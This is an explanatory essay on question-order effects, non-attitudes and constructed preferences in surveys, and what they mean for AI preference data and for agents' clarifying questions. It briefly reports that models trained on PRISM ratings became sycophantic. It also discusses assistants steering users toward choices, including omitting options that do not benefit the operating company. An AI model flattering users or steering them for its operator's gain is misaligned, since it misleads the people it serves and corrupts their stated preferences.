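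The order hardly affected comparisons between countries. Across countries, the share saying yes when a question came first correlated at .91 to .99 with the share saying yes when it came second. A researcher who wants to know whether Danes or Canadians are more permissive can use either order. But an agent has to decide whether this manager's answer is yes or no, which depends on the level of agreement and not just on how groups compare.

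### Small averages can hide large shifts

Unexpected order effects seem rare in surveys. Smith compared 358 questions that appeared in different contexts in the 1988 General Social Survey and judged that six showed real effects. Together with an earlier study, this suggests about one effect for every 40 to 60 questions. Smith thought this was an underestimate, because surveys usually keep questions on the same topic, which are the most likely to affect each other, together in a fixed order. An agent's clarifying questions nearly always concern the same task, so they too are more likely to affect each other.

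The average effect may also be a poor guide to the effect on any one person. In eight of the ten experiments that Smith could examine, the effect depended partly or wholly on how people had answered the earlier question. For example, asking about marriage just before asking about general happiness raised the share who called themselves very happy from 47.5% to 56.1% among people with very happy marriages. Among other married people, the share rose only from 8.8% to 11.5%.

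Some groups may move in opposite directions. In another experiment, respondents answered a question about their confidence in major companies either before or after responding to six statements expressing alienation, such as "the rich get richer and the poor get poorer". Among people who agreed with three of the statements, the share with a great deal of confidence was 33.0% when the companies came first and 10.1% when the statements did. Among those who agreed with none, the share was 40.0% when the companies came first and 51.5% when the statements did. That last group had only 108 people, so the rise could be chance. Even if it is, opposite shifts can hide order effects in an average. If half of all users shift up by ten points and half shift down by ten, the average effect is zero even though every answer has moved.

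Smith had expected the strongest effects at the most alienated end of the scale, but found them in the middle. Smith suspected that many people in the middle had no firm view and were easier to sway.

### The QQ equality

Although the direction of an order effect is hard to predict, Wang and Busemeyer derived a rule about its shape. Suppose half of a sample answers yes/no question A and then B, and the other half answers B and then A. Write p(AyBn) for the share who say yes to A and then no to B, and so on. The QQ equality, short for "quantum question", is:

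p(AyBn) + p(AnBy) = p(ByAn) + p(BnAy)

In words, the share of people who give mixed answers, yes to one question and no to the other, is the same in both orders. The Gallup poll on Clinton and Gore fits closely, counting only people who answered yes or no to both questions:

| Whom respondents called honest | Clinton first | Gore first |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 48.99% | 56.25% |
| Only Clinton | 4.47% | 2.55% |
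| Only Gore | 17.67% | 19.91% |
| Neither | 28.86% | 21.30% |
| Mixed answers (only Clinton or only Gore) | 22.14% | 22.46% |

The share of respondents who trusted only one of the two men differed by about 0.3 percentage points between the two question orders, even though among these respondents Clinton's rating moved by 5.3 points and Gore's by 9.5. Starting with Gore instead of Clinton mostly moved people from trusting neither man to trusting both. The equality therefore means that the "both" group gains whatever the "neither" group loses, not that order is harmless.

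Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014), in *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*, tested the rule on 70 national surveys, with 651 to 3,006 participants each, and two laboratory experiments. They chose four of the surveys for their known order effects. The other 66 were all the available surveys in which Pew had varied the order of two questions during one decade. Costello and Watts reprint the results for these 66 in *Invariants in probabilistic reasoning*. Taken together, the surveys showed clear order effects (p = 0.0004) but no significant departure from the rule (p = 0.46).

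The equality fails when something besides the earlier question changes between the two orders. In 1999, Gallup asked whether the banned baseball players Pete Rose and Shoeless Joe Jackson should be eligible for the Hall of Fame. Before asking about each man, interviewers explained what he had done. Mixed answers made up 34% with Rose first and 19% with Jackson first. Wang and Busemeyer had expected the failure, because the explanations gave respondents new information between the questions. An agent that describes the consequences of each option also adds information between questions, so developers shouldn't expect the equality to hold there.

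The model is "quantum" in its mathematics and doesn't require quantum physics in the brain. It represents a person's belief as an arrow of length one and each possible answer as a direction. The probability of an answer is the squared length of the arrow's projection onto that direction. Once the person has answered, the arrow points in the direction of that answer, and the probabilities for the next question are calculated from its new position.

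Wang and Busemeyer give a simplified example in which the chance of a yes is 0.70 for Clinton and 0.96 for Gore when each comes first. The two "yes" directions are 45 degrees apart, which makes the chance of a yes to the second question 0.5 whatever the first answer was. The 0.26 gap between Clinton and Gore therefore disappears when each comes second, and in either order half the pairs of answers are a yes to one and a no to the other.

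The model predicted the equality before anyone had tested it, without any numbers fitted to the data, which is rare in psychology and counts in its favor. But other processes produce the same equality. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, gives a simple one. Suppose people repeat their first answer with probability *r*, and otherwise answer the second question as if it had come first. If the shares saying yes to A and B in first position are *a* and *b*, the share of mixed answers is:

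(1 − r) × [a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b]

Swapping *a* and *b* leaves this unchanged, so the equality holds exactly, with nothing more exotic than a habit of repeating oneself.

This process can't fully explain order effects, because it only pulls answers together, and the ratings of Gingrich and Dole moved apart. Kang also notes that it makes order effects proportional to the gap between the two ratings when each question is asked first, but Wang and colleagues found almost no such relation in their surveys (a correlation of .04). Other researchers have proposed richer classical accounts. Costello and Watts explain the equality with ordinary probability, random noise and priming by the earlier question. *Classic-Probability Accounts Of Mirrored (Quantum-Like) Order Effects In Human Judgments* uses a broader class of models in which people repeat choices.

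Khrennikov, Basieva and colleagues (2014), in *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements*, showed that the standard quantum model can't combine order effects with repeated answers. People asked about Clinton, then Gore, then Clinton again would usually be expected to repeat their first answer, but under the model the question about Gore should make the second answer about Clinton uncertain again. Busemeyer and Wang (2017), in *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?*, tested this with 325 participants and 12 sets of issues, and reported that the results favored the quantum prediction. The equality is well supported in surveys, but it doesn't establish which mental process produces it.

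### Order effects in feedback on AI

Beck and colleagues (2024) found that the judgments of people labeling training data also depended on the order in which they saw the items. Question order mattered too in Kern and colleagues' hate speech experiment. Labelers who went through all the tweets twice, once for each label, used each label less often when it came second, though fatigue could explain some of the drop.

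*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) found much smaller order effects in preferences about AI. It analyzed data from 1,396 people who had rated, from 0 to 100, how important attributes such as factuality, safety and creativity were in AI responses. Each person saw the attributes in a random order. An attribute's position in the list shifted its average rating by at most 1.4 points, and the shifts were not jointly significant.

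This is reassuring about estimates of what people value on average. It is weaker evidence that order doesn't change each person's answers, because an attribute in fifth place could follow any of the others. If creativity loses points straight after safety and gains them straight after fluency, an analysis by position will average the two and show little effect. Smith's results also call for caution, because they suggest that people with different views can shift in different directions.

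### Random order or the best next question

Survey organizations often deal with order effects by randomizing the order of questions, as Pew Research Center did for *Polling on the deficit*. Pew asked 1,024 people three separate questions, in random order, about whether reducing the US budget deficit mattered more than keeping up spending on the military, on programs for the poor, and on Social Security and Medicare. When the Social Security and Medicare question came first, 63% chose to maintain benefits, compared with 72% when it came later.

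Each program had the same chance of coming first, so none gained an unfair advantage over the others, but the order effect still raised the overall figure. About two-thirds of people heard the question later, so the overall figure was about 63 + (2/3) × 9 = 69%. When Pew asked this question alone in March 2013, the figure was 57%. The rise from 57% to 69% is 12 points, but it is only about 6 points when the comparison uses only people who heard the question first. Pew decided not to report the trend.

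With only one user, randomizing the order of questions just makes the bias random, as it does with the order of options. A manager might rate a feature's importance at 60 out of 100 if asked about it on its own, but 70 if asked after another question. The agent gets only one of these ratings, so it can't tell how much the order changed the answer. Asking again in the opposite order is unlikely to help, because the manager may well remember the first answer and repeat it.

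Randomizing question order also conflicts with choosing each question based on the last answer, which spares the manager irrelevant questions. If the manager says that the caretaker will type in the readings, the agent should ask which devices the caretaker has. If the meter will send them automatically, the agent should ask for the meter's model. But choosing questions this way makes order effects very hard to measure. Users who reach a question by different routes have already given different answers, so any difference in their next answers could come from the order or from the users themselves. A mistaken tap also does more damage, because the next question depends on it.

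The agent should ask the manager whichever question is most useful next, because a random order doesn't benefit a single user. A developer who wants to measure order effects can still randomize two questions that every user will be asked, such as who will enter the readings and how long to keep them, and then let the agent adapt its later questions to the answers. This works only if the agent words the two questions the same way each time.

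The agent can also put the question with the most serious consequences first. The answer will still depend on the request and the question's wording, but no other question will have influenced it. When two questions are closely linked, showing them on one screen lets the manager see both before answering and change either answer. One question may still influence the other, but inconsistent answers will be easier to notice.

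### Testing question order on simulated users

Kang's audit suggests that a language model playing the user is a poor substitute for people when developers test both question orders, though it could save them time. Kang tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model, on 18 pairs of questions, ten of them from real surveys. For each pair, Kang recorded the probability the model gave to each answer to the first question, then continued the conversation once with each possible answer and recorded the probabilities for the second question. Repeating this in the opposite order gave all the shares needed to check the QQ equality.

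For 17 of the 18 pairs, the model's answers were nearly fixed, with one answer having a probability above 99% in more than half of the measurements. Telling the model to answer as a survey respondent from the year of the original poll left seven of eight pairs nearly fixed. A human sample divides over most questions because it contains people with different views. One model is closer to a single respondent with rigid opinions, so asking it the same question many times doesn't reproduce a population's range of views.

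Changing the order of the questions often flipped these rigid answers completely, and so did changing details that should not matter, such as which of the model's two options was labeled A and which B. Kang ran each of the 13 pairs in this format twice, swapping the labels the second time. For one pair, the swap changed the difference between the two mixed shares from −56 to +92 percentage points. In the Clinton and Gore poll, that difference was −0.3 points. Four of the 13 pairs satisfied the equality with one labeling and violated it with the other.

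Even satisfying the equality could be misleading. For one pair of questions, the model always answered no to both in one order, but answered yes to both 39% of the time in the other. Because it never answered yes to one question and no to the other, it satisfied the equality perfectly despite a 39-point order effect.

Larger models may do better, and Kang suggests combining several personas or models to get more varied answers. Simulated users have other weaknesses, such as replying more helpfully than real ones. For now, a developer could use simulated users to look for pairs of questions worth testing, provided the order effect persists when labels are swapped and when the wording changes slightly. Measuring how much the order affects users' answers still requires asking real users the questions in both orders.

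## Answers without a settled preference behind them

Even a user who understands a question and answers it carefully may have no preference to report. Suppose the coding agent asks whether the program's weekly summary of gas use should be a chart, a table or a short text. The manager thinks for a moment and taps "chart". But they have never received a summary like this and don't know what they would do with one. If the agent asked again next week, they might tap "table".

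### Three explanations for an unstable answer

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political questions months apart often contradicted themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the answers looked close to random on several issues, which suggested that many people had no opinion to measure. They answered anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981) places the idea that people answer without having an opinion among studies of voters in the 1950s that clashed with the classic picture of a rational citizenry.

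Non-attitudes are hard to spot because a random answer often repeats by luck. Suppose a survey asks the same yes/no question twice. 30% of people hold a settled view, and everyone else picks yes or no at random each time, with equal odds. Then 65% will give the same answer twice, which includes the 30% with a settled view and half of the other 70%. More than half of those people (35 out of 65) have no settled view.

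Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, offered a different explanation. They thought most people hold conflicting ideas about most political issues and answer from whichever ideas come to mind first. People who are invited to discuss an issue in an interview regularly raise points on both sides. The manager may know that the board likes charts and that the engineers want exact figures, and tap "chart" because the board meets on Thursday. Their explanation accounts for changes in answers over time and for the effects of wording and question order, since all of these can bring a different idea to mind.

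On this account, thinking longer should make answers more consistent. Suppose seven in ten of the manager's ideas favor a chart, and each comes to mind independently. If the manager answers from a single idea, they will give the same answer on two occasions 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). If they go with the majority of three ideas, they will do so 66% of the time. Someone with no relevant ideas gains nothing from thinking longer. Zaller later concluded that the fuller theory in his 1992 book had overlooked some attitudes that are harder to shape.

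The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *The construction of preference* (1995) that people often construct a preference while answering instead of revealing one they already had. His main evidence was preference reversals, which he and Sarah Lichtenstein had reported in 1971. For example, when people are offered a 90% chance of $10 or a 10% chance of $90, each worth $9 on average, they tend to choose the first bet but put a higher price on the second. This violates the assumption in theories of rational choice that equivalent ways of asking will rank options in the same order.

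In *Preference reversals and the measurement of environmental values*, Irwin, Slovic and colleagues name two main causes of preference reversals. In the compatibility effect, people give more weight to information that resembles the answer they must give, so naming a price in dollars draws their attention to dollar amounts. In the prominence effect, people give more weight to the attribute they consider most important when they are choosing. Irwin and colleagues showed that the two effects together produce predictable reversals when people compare cleaner air with better consumer goods. Simon and colleagues (2008) repeat earlier researchers' comparison of preferences to architecture rather than archaeology, because people build their preferences instead of uncovering them.

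These explanations give the agent different reasons to distrust the tap on "chart". If the manager has no view, the tap contains no information and the agent may as well choose the format itself. If the manager has mixed feelings, the tap is a weak sign of which way they lean, and mentioning the engineers might change their answer. If the manager formed the preference in response to the menu, it may be sincere, but a different menu could have produced a different, equally sincere one.

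### Opinions about a law that did not exist

Around 1980, the political scientist George Bishop asked survey respondents whether the Public Affairs Act of 1975 should be repealed. No such act existed, but one third of respondents gave a firm opinion, according to the University of Cincinnati's *How two academics are trying to break the outrage cycle* (2019). Bishop called these answers pseudo-opinions.

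Bishop, Tuchfarber and Oldendick (1986), in *Opinions on Fictitious Issues*, tested why people give opinions on issues that don't exist. They used three invented issues and gave different parts of the sample different versions of the questions. A substantial number of people gave opinions, which Bishop and colleagues attributed largely to pressure to answer, created by how the questions were asked and how interviewers handled "don't know" responses. In Britain, Sturgis and Smith (2010), in *Fictitious issues revisited*, also found that a significant minority were willing to evaluate policies that did not exist.

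Opinions about an imaginary law aren't necessarily random. By Grice's maxims, a cooperative interviewer wouldn't ask about a law that doesn't exist, so respondents may guess what it does and answer from their general view of government. Similarly, a manager who knows nothing about databases may say yes when an agent asks whether to "normalize the schema", because it sounds tidy. The answer reflects the manager's liking for tidiness, which has little bearing on how to arrange the data.

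The obvious remedy is to offer "don't know" as an answer. Supporters say it lets people without an opinion admit that instead of inventing one, and Bishop and colleagues' results are a good argument for making it easy to choose. Critics object that it also attracts people who would have found an opinion if they had made an effort, as Krosnick's theory of satisficing holds. Most of the studies of "don't know" answers in Roberts's review found at least one effect that the theory predicts.

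Both sides can be right, because people may choose "don't know" when they have no view or when they lack the patience to give one. Counting the "don't knows" can't separate the two groups. Researchers could press a random half of those who say "don't know" for an answer, then ask them the same question a few weeks later. If the two answers matched no more often than chance, most of these people probably had no view.

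People asked to compare two options may also answer without a settled preference. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) describes labelers who made aesthetic comparisons and could declare a tie. One labeler never declared a tie, another did in 25.7% of comparisons, and those who declared more ties agreed less with the group. The paper suggests that excessive ties hid real differences in quality. But labelers who saw no difference may have been right to say so, since the others could have agreed with one another by favoring the same superficial feature.

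PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023, is a more encouraging example. In it, 1,500 people from 75 countries rated responses from 21 AI models and could answer "not applicable" when judging a response on a particular attribute. Chen and colleagues report that participants chose this option most often when asked about their values or about diversity of viewpoints after conversations on a topic of their own choice (21% and 19%). Many of those conversations presumably had nothing to do with either, so people seem to have used the option appropriately.

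When an assistant asks a manager how to format a summary, it could offer two ways to answer without choosing a format, instead of one. "I don't mind" lets the assistant choose. "I'd need to see it" means the manager may well care but can't tell yet, so the assistant should show an example before treating anything as settled.

### Rating and ranking AI responses

Developers learn what people want from both ratings and choices, and the two can disagree, just as prices and choices do. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 PRISM participants back after two years to talk to four models side by side. At the end of each conversation, participants ranked the models and rated each from 0 to 100. The top-rated model also ranked first in 68.8% of trials, compared with 25% expected by chance. So in nearly a third of trials, a participant's favorite depended on whether the researchers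 used the ranking or the rating.

*Peering Through Preferences* (2023) helps explain why ratings and rankings of AI responses can disagree. Labelers had to give reasons for their judgments of pairs of responses. When they ranked the responses, they wrote about the differences between them, such as one being "a bit unnatural". A labeler who rates each response separately has less reason to notice such differences. The paper concludes that the feedback format systematically changes what labelers prefer. Ratings do have the advantage of showing how much better the preferred response is.

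In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, labelers agreed more when they compared two items than when they scored each on a five-point scale. Each labeler's ranking had a correlation with the group's of 0.78 to 0.92 when they compared items and 0.71 to 0.87 when they scored them. Labelers also differed in how often they used the ends of the scale, with 1s and 5s making up anywhere from 10% to 81% of a labeler's scores. These differences matter when a developer pools scores from many people, but they matter less to an assistant with one user, because a user who scores everything harshly can still give the better draft a higher score.

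Some preferences about AI appear to last. When Kirk and colleagues showed participants their own 2023 descriptions of ideal AI behavior, 92% agreed that these still reflected what they wanted. That figure is probably an overestimate, because people tend to confirm an earlier answer when they see it again. Almost half (46.8%) edited their description, though usually only a little.

### Rating the same response twice

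Reinforcement learning from human feedback rests on three assumptions: labelers have preferences, the task captures them, and combining many judgments recovers what people want. Ghafouri and colleagues say researchers have mostly argued about the third and neglected the first two. They sort labelers' answers into four categories: non-attitudes, constructed preferences, measurement artifacts (failures of the task, such as a labeler misreading it) and genuine preferences. A labeler who consistently takes "helpful" to mean "informative" would pass any consistency test, so finding such differences in interpretation requires other methods, such as interviews.

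To test for non-attitudes, they looked in PRISM for people who had rated an identical response to the same prompt from the same model more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. They found 44 cases and classified each, partly by judging whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about it.

| Category | Cases | Average gap in points | Example | Recommended treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
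| Non-attitude | 25 (56.8%) | 36.5 | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" in reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | 14 (31.8%) | 33.1 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | 4 (9.1%) | 31.0 | A response that only repeated the prompt: 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen labelers |
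| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2.3%) | 22.0 | A model's agreement with a political statement: 63 and 85 | Use for training |

These percentages describe a small sample chosen because the ratings were inconsistent, so they don't show how common non-attitudes are in PRISM, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge. They present as support for their categories the fact that all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges were classified as non-attitudes. But one of their criteria for a non-attitude was the absence of any plausible preference, which largely guaranteed this result.

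A simpler possible explanation is that participants scored the same greeting differently because they saw it next to different responses. At the start of each PRISM conversation, they rated up to four responses side by side and then continued with the model they had rated highest. "Hi there! How can I help you today?" could reasonably get 100 next to a garbled response and 10 next to one from a model the participant would rather talk to. The ratings would then reflect a choice between models, which can't be seen from the greeting alone.

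Ghafouri and colleagues also claim that the typical PRISM participant gave conflicting scores to 56.4% of the similar pairs they rated, but this figure needs caution too. They report a similar rate, about 55%, in an appendix for 43,933 pairs with similar prompts. Pairing the different responses that each person saw to the same opening prompt would produce roughly that many pairs. People should rate different responses differently, so many of these "conflicts" may not be real inconsistencies. In the main analysis, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent.

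For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate how harmful 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues tested the effect of rewording with three pairs of these prompts that they considered equivalent apart from their wording. In 16.7% of cases, the same person's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another version.

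Four other pairs contained one prompt that was clearly worse, such as a more graphic request about cruelty to a cat. In 7.9% of cases, people rated the worse prompt at least 15 points less harmful than the other. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret these reversals as non-attitudes and the large gaps between equivalent prompts as constructed preferences. But the reactor prompts differed in their technical terms, and one mentioned maximizing power output, which may sound harmless to someone who knows nothing about reactors. That person could have a firm view on sabotage but have misunderstood the prompt.

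### How many harm judgments change?

The paper's appendix describes a simulation that repeatedly drew five labelers and took a majority vote on whether each PluriHarms prompt was harmful. Compared with drawing from everyone, removing the less consistent half of labelers changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11.3%. The paper's headline figure for this effect is 18.6%, which seems to include the 11 prompts whose verdict changed when the simulation drew only from the less consistent half. The two counts add up to 28, or 18.7%.

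"Inconsistent" also has an unusual meaning here, because nobody rated the same PluriHarms prompt twice. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the prompts into themes such as privacy or child harm, and calculated for each person and theme:

inconsistency = (variance of the person's ratings within the theme) / (average variance of equally many of that person's ratings drawn at random)

A labeler who gives similar ratings to every prompt on a theme gets a low inconsistency score. But Li and colleagues deliberately wrote prompts that ranged from benign to clearly harmful, so a labeler who carefully separates mild privacy prompts from severe ones will look more inconsistent than one who rates them all at 90.

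The more consistent half of labelers rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average, which Ghafouri and colleagues take as evidence that inconsistency makes verdicts more lenient. The gap could instead mean that people who judge by topic are stricter than people who judge each prompt on its details. The simulation shows that the choice of labelers affects the outcome, but not which labelers' preferences are more genuine.

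### Noise, averaging or inattention

Ghafouri and colleagues consider the objection that richer statistical models of noisy answers could account for the inconsistencies. They reply that the categories need different treatment, because a constructed preference contains some information as long as the wording stays the same, whereas a non-attitude contains none. This is a good reason to separate them if researchers can tell them apart, which for now depends on judgment.

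Defenders of current practice also argue that inconsistencies average out over many labelers, and the rewording test partly supports them. For a pair of questions about finding security flaws in an app, 22.2% of people gave ratings more than 30 points apart, but the averages were 48.2 and 49.3, so the inconsistencies largely cancelled out. The average rating of the reactor request, however, fell from 79.6 to 64.7 when the wording changed, and adding labelers would not remove that shift.

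The hardest objection to dismiss is that inconsistent labelers weren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persist among labelers who pass attention checks, and vary with content and wording. But in Goldammer and colleagues' experiment, attention checks with a strict cutoff missed most of the people who were careless for only part of a questionnaire. Content could also affect attention, since few people will think hard about how to rate a greeting, and not caring about greetings may be much the same as not paying attention to them.

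Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing labelers 5% of items a second time, which would add $250 to a $5,000 project. This would measure how often people give the same rating twice, including the consistent cases missing from the PRISM analysis. They say it is still an open question whether removing or discounting unstable ratings produces better models.

### What people say matters and what they rate highly

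If people have settled preferences, what they say they value should be reflected in how they rate responses. Chen and colleagues tested this with 29,347 PRISM ratings from people who had said, before talking to any model, how important seven attributes were to them. They compared each participant's ratings of different responses to the same prompt to see whether people who gave an attribute higher priority also gave more credit to responses that had more of it.

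The result depended on how they measured the attribute. One method used a single feature of the text, such as the count of numbers and capitalized words for "factual and informative". Another combined 12 text features, weighted by how well they predicted what participants perceived. The last used other participants' opinions of the model that had written the response.

| How the researchers measured an attribute | Average link between priorities and ratings, in rating points |
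|---|---|
| One text feature | 0.00 |
| Twelve text features combined | 0.33 |
| Other people's opinions of the model | 0.85 |

The text features were poor substitutes for the attributes. The count of numbers and capitalized words had almost no relation to how factual participants found a response (0.01), and even response length was a better guide (0.09). A researcher with only the first measure would therefore conclude, on weak evidence, that people's stated priorities have nothing to do with what they reward.

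The 0.85 has weaknesses as well. Averaging many people's opinions gives a more reliable measure than a single text feature, and that alone would strengthen the link. Models that scored well on one attribute also tended to score well on the others. To check whether the link was specific to each attribute, Chen and colleagues matched each priority with the wrong attribute, such as safety with creativity. The link disappeared (−0.06, compared with 0.93 for the correct matches in the same kind of analysis). People's priorities therefore do seem to mean something, although the effect is small on a 100-point scale.

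The priorities gave very little information about length, the text feature most strongly linked to ratings. Participants' own comments were more informative. Those who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave less credit for length, even when Chen and colleagues counted only requests from earlier conversations. An agent deciding how long the gas summary should be will learn more by asking about length than by asking whether the manager values clarity or detail.

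None of this helped much in predicting an individual's next choice. A general model that knew nothing about the individual ranked pairs of responses correctly 65.8% of the time. Adding the individual's comments raised this by 0.13 percentage points, whereas using a better general model raised it by 1.11. Participants did differ in their tastes, but Chen and colleagues had a median of only six conversations per person, too few to estimate any one person's tastes precisely.

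### Helping users find out what they want

When users don't know what they want, a better-worded question may not help. The manager can't say whether they prefer a chart or a table, but if the agent shows them last month's readings in both forms, they may immediately notice that a sudden jump in gas use is hard to see in the table. The agent should keep these examples small and easy to discard, and assume the manager's reaction applies only to this summary.

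*DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trains models to work this way. Its example is someone who asks for a personal essay in "a unique tone" but can't specify it. After seeing one draft that is too emotional and another that is too distant, the person realizes they want something restrained but still revealing.

Kim and colleagues represent intent as a set of requirements that grows during the conversation:

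requirements after a response = requirements before it + refinements the response brought to light

Users can discover a more specific preference when the assistant asks about it directly or shows it in a draft. Someone who wants a poem about an animal may realize from a draft about a dog that they want the poem to be about a pet, and only then be able to realize that they want a cat. Until then, they can't ask for a cat, and asking them "What type of pet?" doesn't help.

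Kim and colleagues needed to count users' undiscovered wishes for training, so they simulated the users. A language model listed the specific requirements that an existing story, article or drawing met, made them gradually more general, and arranged them in a tree. A simulated user started with a few general requirements and discovered more specific ones as the conversation went on. The user could also discover a requirement after several near misses, because people learn from seeing what they don't want.

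Each response earned a point for every new requirement it brought to light, minus a penalty for length:

reward = new requirements − min(0.001 × tokens over the limit, 1)

Tokens are words or pieces of words, and the limit was 250 for most of the training. A 750-token response that revealed two requirements would earn 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 points. Kim and colleagues used these scores to select good conversations, then trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, to imitate them. Next, they trained the models to favor higher-scoring responses over lower-scoring ones. They also trained one version of Qwen directly on the reward.

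In simulated conversations about creative writing, that version of Qwen scored 45.2% for discovery. The original Qwen scored 39.0% when Kim and colleagues instructed it to help users discover their intent, and it used about 50% more tokens. These scores exclude requirements that either every model or no model uncovered. On articles, however, the best trained version of Llama did no better than the original. Training Qwen only to imitate good conversations made it offer options turn after turn, when it should sometimes have picked one and developed it.

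Instructions alone made Llama worse in all three kinds of task, mainly because it asked clarifying questions that the simulated users couldn't answer. This is a useful warning, but the result is partly due to the study's rules, which prevented simulated users from stating a wish they hadn't yet discovered. A real user may think of a good answer when asked an open question.

Kim and colleagues also had 75 people write a story, poem or essay with one of three versions of Qwen. Among those who used the trained model, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the original and 72% for the original with instructions. If each group had 25 people, these would be 21, 20 and 18 people, and the trained model would lead the original by one person. Participants also finished faster with the trained model. Some said it had anticipated what they were thinking, but others found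 its options overwhelming.

### When help becomes steering

In Kim and colleagues' simulation, the model can't steer anyone, because users can only discover wishes that were in their tree from the start. Kim and colleagues recognize that real users may begin with no direction and construct their intent during the conversation, which gives the assistant more influence. A model that has learned to draw out hidden wishes will behave the same way with these users, but it will help create the wishes it appears to find.

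People's satisfaction with the result doesn't rule this out. Only four of the 75 conversations contained a real change of mind, such as switching from fantasy to something grounded in reality. Kim and colleagues take this as support for their assumption that people keep the wishes they discover. But changes of mind could also be rare because people settled on whatever they saw first, and Kim and colleagues cite research in which people struggled to move away from a polished draft.

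Kirk and colleagues found that models trained on PRISM participants' ratings became more sycophantic, meaning that they flattered and agreed with people too much. Each extra point of sycophancy on a ten-point scale was associated with 2.25 more rating points out of 100, after allowing for length and other traits. An assistant that learns from users' immediate satisfaction may therefore learn to make them feel understood, whether or not it has understood them.

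Some influence is unavoidable. If the manager has no view about the summary, the first example they see will help to form one, and withholding examples would leave them without one. The influence matters more if a different first example would easily have led them to a different choice. A developer can test this by randomly varying which example comes first. If most users keep whichever format they see first, whether chart or table, the agent is in effect choosing for them. It can still do so when little is at stake, but it shouldn't record the result as something the user wanted.

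The agent can also reduce its influence by tying the choice to a purpose the user already has. The manager may not care about charts but cares about catching a gas leak. The agent can show the week of a past leak as a chart, a table and a short text, and ask which one would have made them call someone. A poem has no such test, so a writing assistant depends more on offering drafts that really differ. In both cases, the assistant is steering the user if it leaves out a suitable option because another one benefits the company that runs it.

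Users seem to want a say in how a model is tailored to them. Kirk and colleagues asked participants how acceptable they found different ways of doing this. Methods that relied on people's own statements and ratings averaged 74.2 out of 100, compared with 52.5 for methods that inferred preferences from data such as chat history or demographics. The participants had just spent most of an hour giving ratings, so they may be more tolerant of questions than most users.

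## Estimating intent from an imperfect answer

When the facilities manager taps "executives", the assistant gets one piece of evidence about who will read the boiler report, but the answer doesn't settle it. The evidence is weak if a manager with a different audience in mind could easily have tapped the same option.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, makes this precise:

P(intent | answer) ∝ P(intent) × P(answer | intent)

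The vertical bar means "given", and ∝ means "is proportional to". P(intent) is the prior probability, or how likely the intent was before the user answered, judging by the request, the user's history and what similar users have wanted. P(answer | intent) is the likelihood, or the chance that a similar user with that intent would give this answer. This term accounts for misread words, suggestive options and hurried taps. The assistant multiplies the two terms for each possible intent, then divides each product by the sum of all the products so the results add up to 1.

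### A tap on the first option

The numbers in this example are invented. Based on the request, the assistant assigns prior probabilities of 0.3 to the executives (A), 0.5 to the technical staff (B) and 0.2 to general readers (C). An attentive user picks the right audience 90% of the time and each of the wrong ones 5% of the time. But 30% of users tap the first option without reading the menu. The first option is A, and the manager taps it.

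| Audience | Prior | Chance of a tap on A | Product | Probability after the tap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.90 = 0.930 | 0.2790 | 0.54 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.335 | 0.1675 | 0.33 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.335 | 0.0670 | 0.13 |

The tap raises the probability of A from 0.30 to only 0.54. If every user were attentive, the probability would rise to 0.89. It would also rise to 0.89 if A came last, because users who don't read the menu would have tapped something else. With A first, about 58% of the taps on it (0.3 out of 0.5135) come from people who haven't read the menu, and those taps carry no information about the audience.

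Response times can help here. Suppose 80% of users who don't read the menu answer within two seconds, compared with 20% of those who do. If the manager takes longer than two seconds to tap A, the probability that A is the intended audience is 0.73. If the manager taps A within two seconds, that probability is 0.39, and B becomes the most likely audience at 0.44.

The result depends heavily on the assumed 30%, which is probably too high for many menus. The average order effect in the Gallup polls was as large as if about 2% of people always took the last option. If only 2% of users tapped the first option without reading, the probability of A would be 0.85. A developer can estimate the share for a particular menu by rotating its options.

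Bayes' rule can't distinguish between intents that lead to the same answer equally often. Suppose managers who want a throwaway script and managers who want something the caretaker can use are both 90% likely to tap "simple". The tap makes both intents more likely relative to "production-ready", but leaves the ratio between them unchanged. Better arithmetic can't fix a label that people misread, so the assistant needs to ask a different question.

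The list of intents can also be incomplete. A manager who has never thought about who will read the report has no audience to infer, so the assistant should include that possibility. Otherwise it will divide the probability among three audiences and be overconfident in one of them. The assistant should also choose the prior carefully, because a prior based on what most managers want requires a manager with unusual needs to give stronger evidence than others to get the right report.

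### The standard model of a choice

In a preference query, the chance of each answer depends on how much better one option seems than the other. Developers usually calculate it with a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, which Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, describes as the backbone of reward modeling, the step that turns people's comparisons into scores for training:

P(A chosen over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

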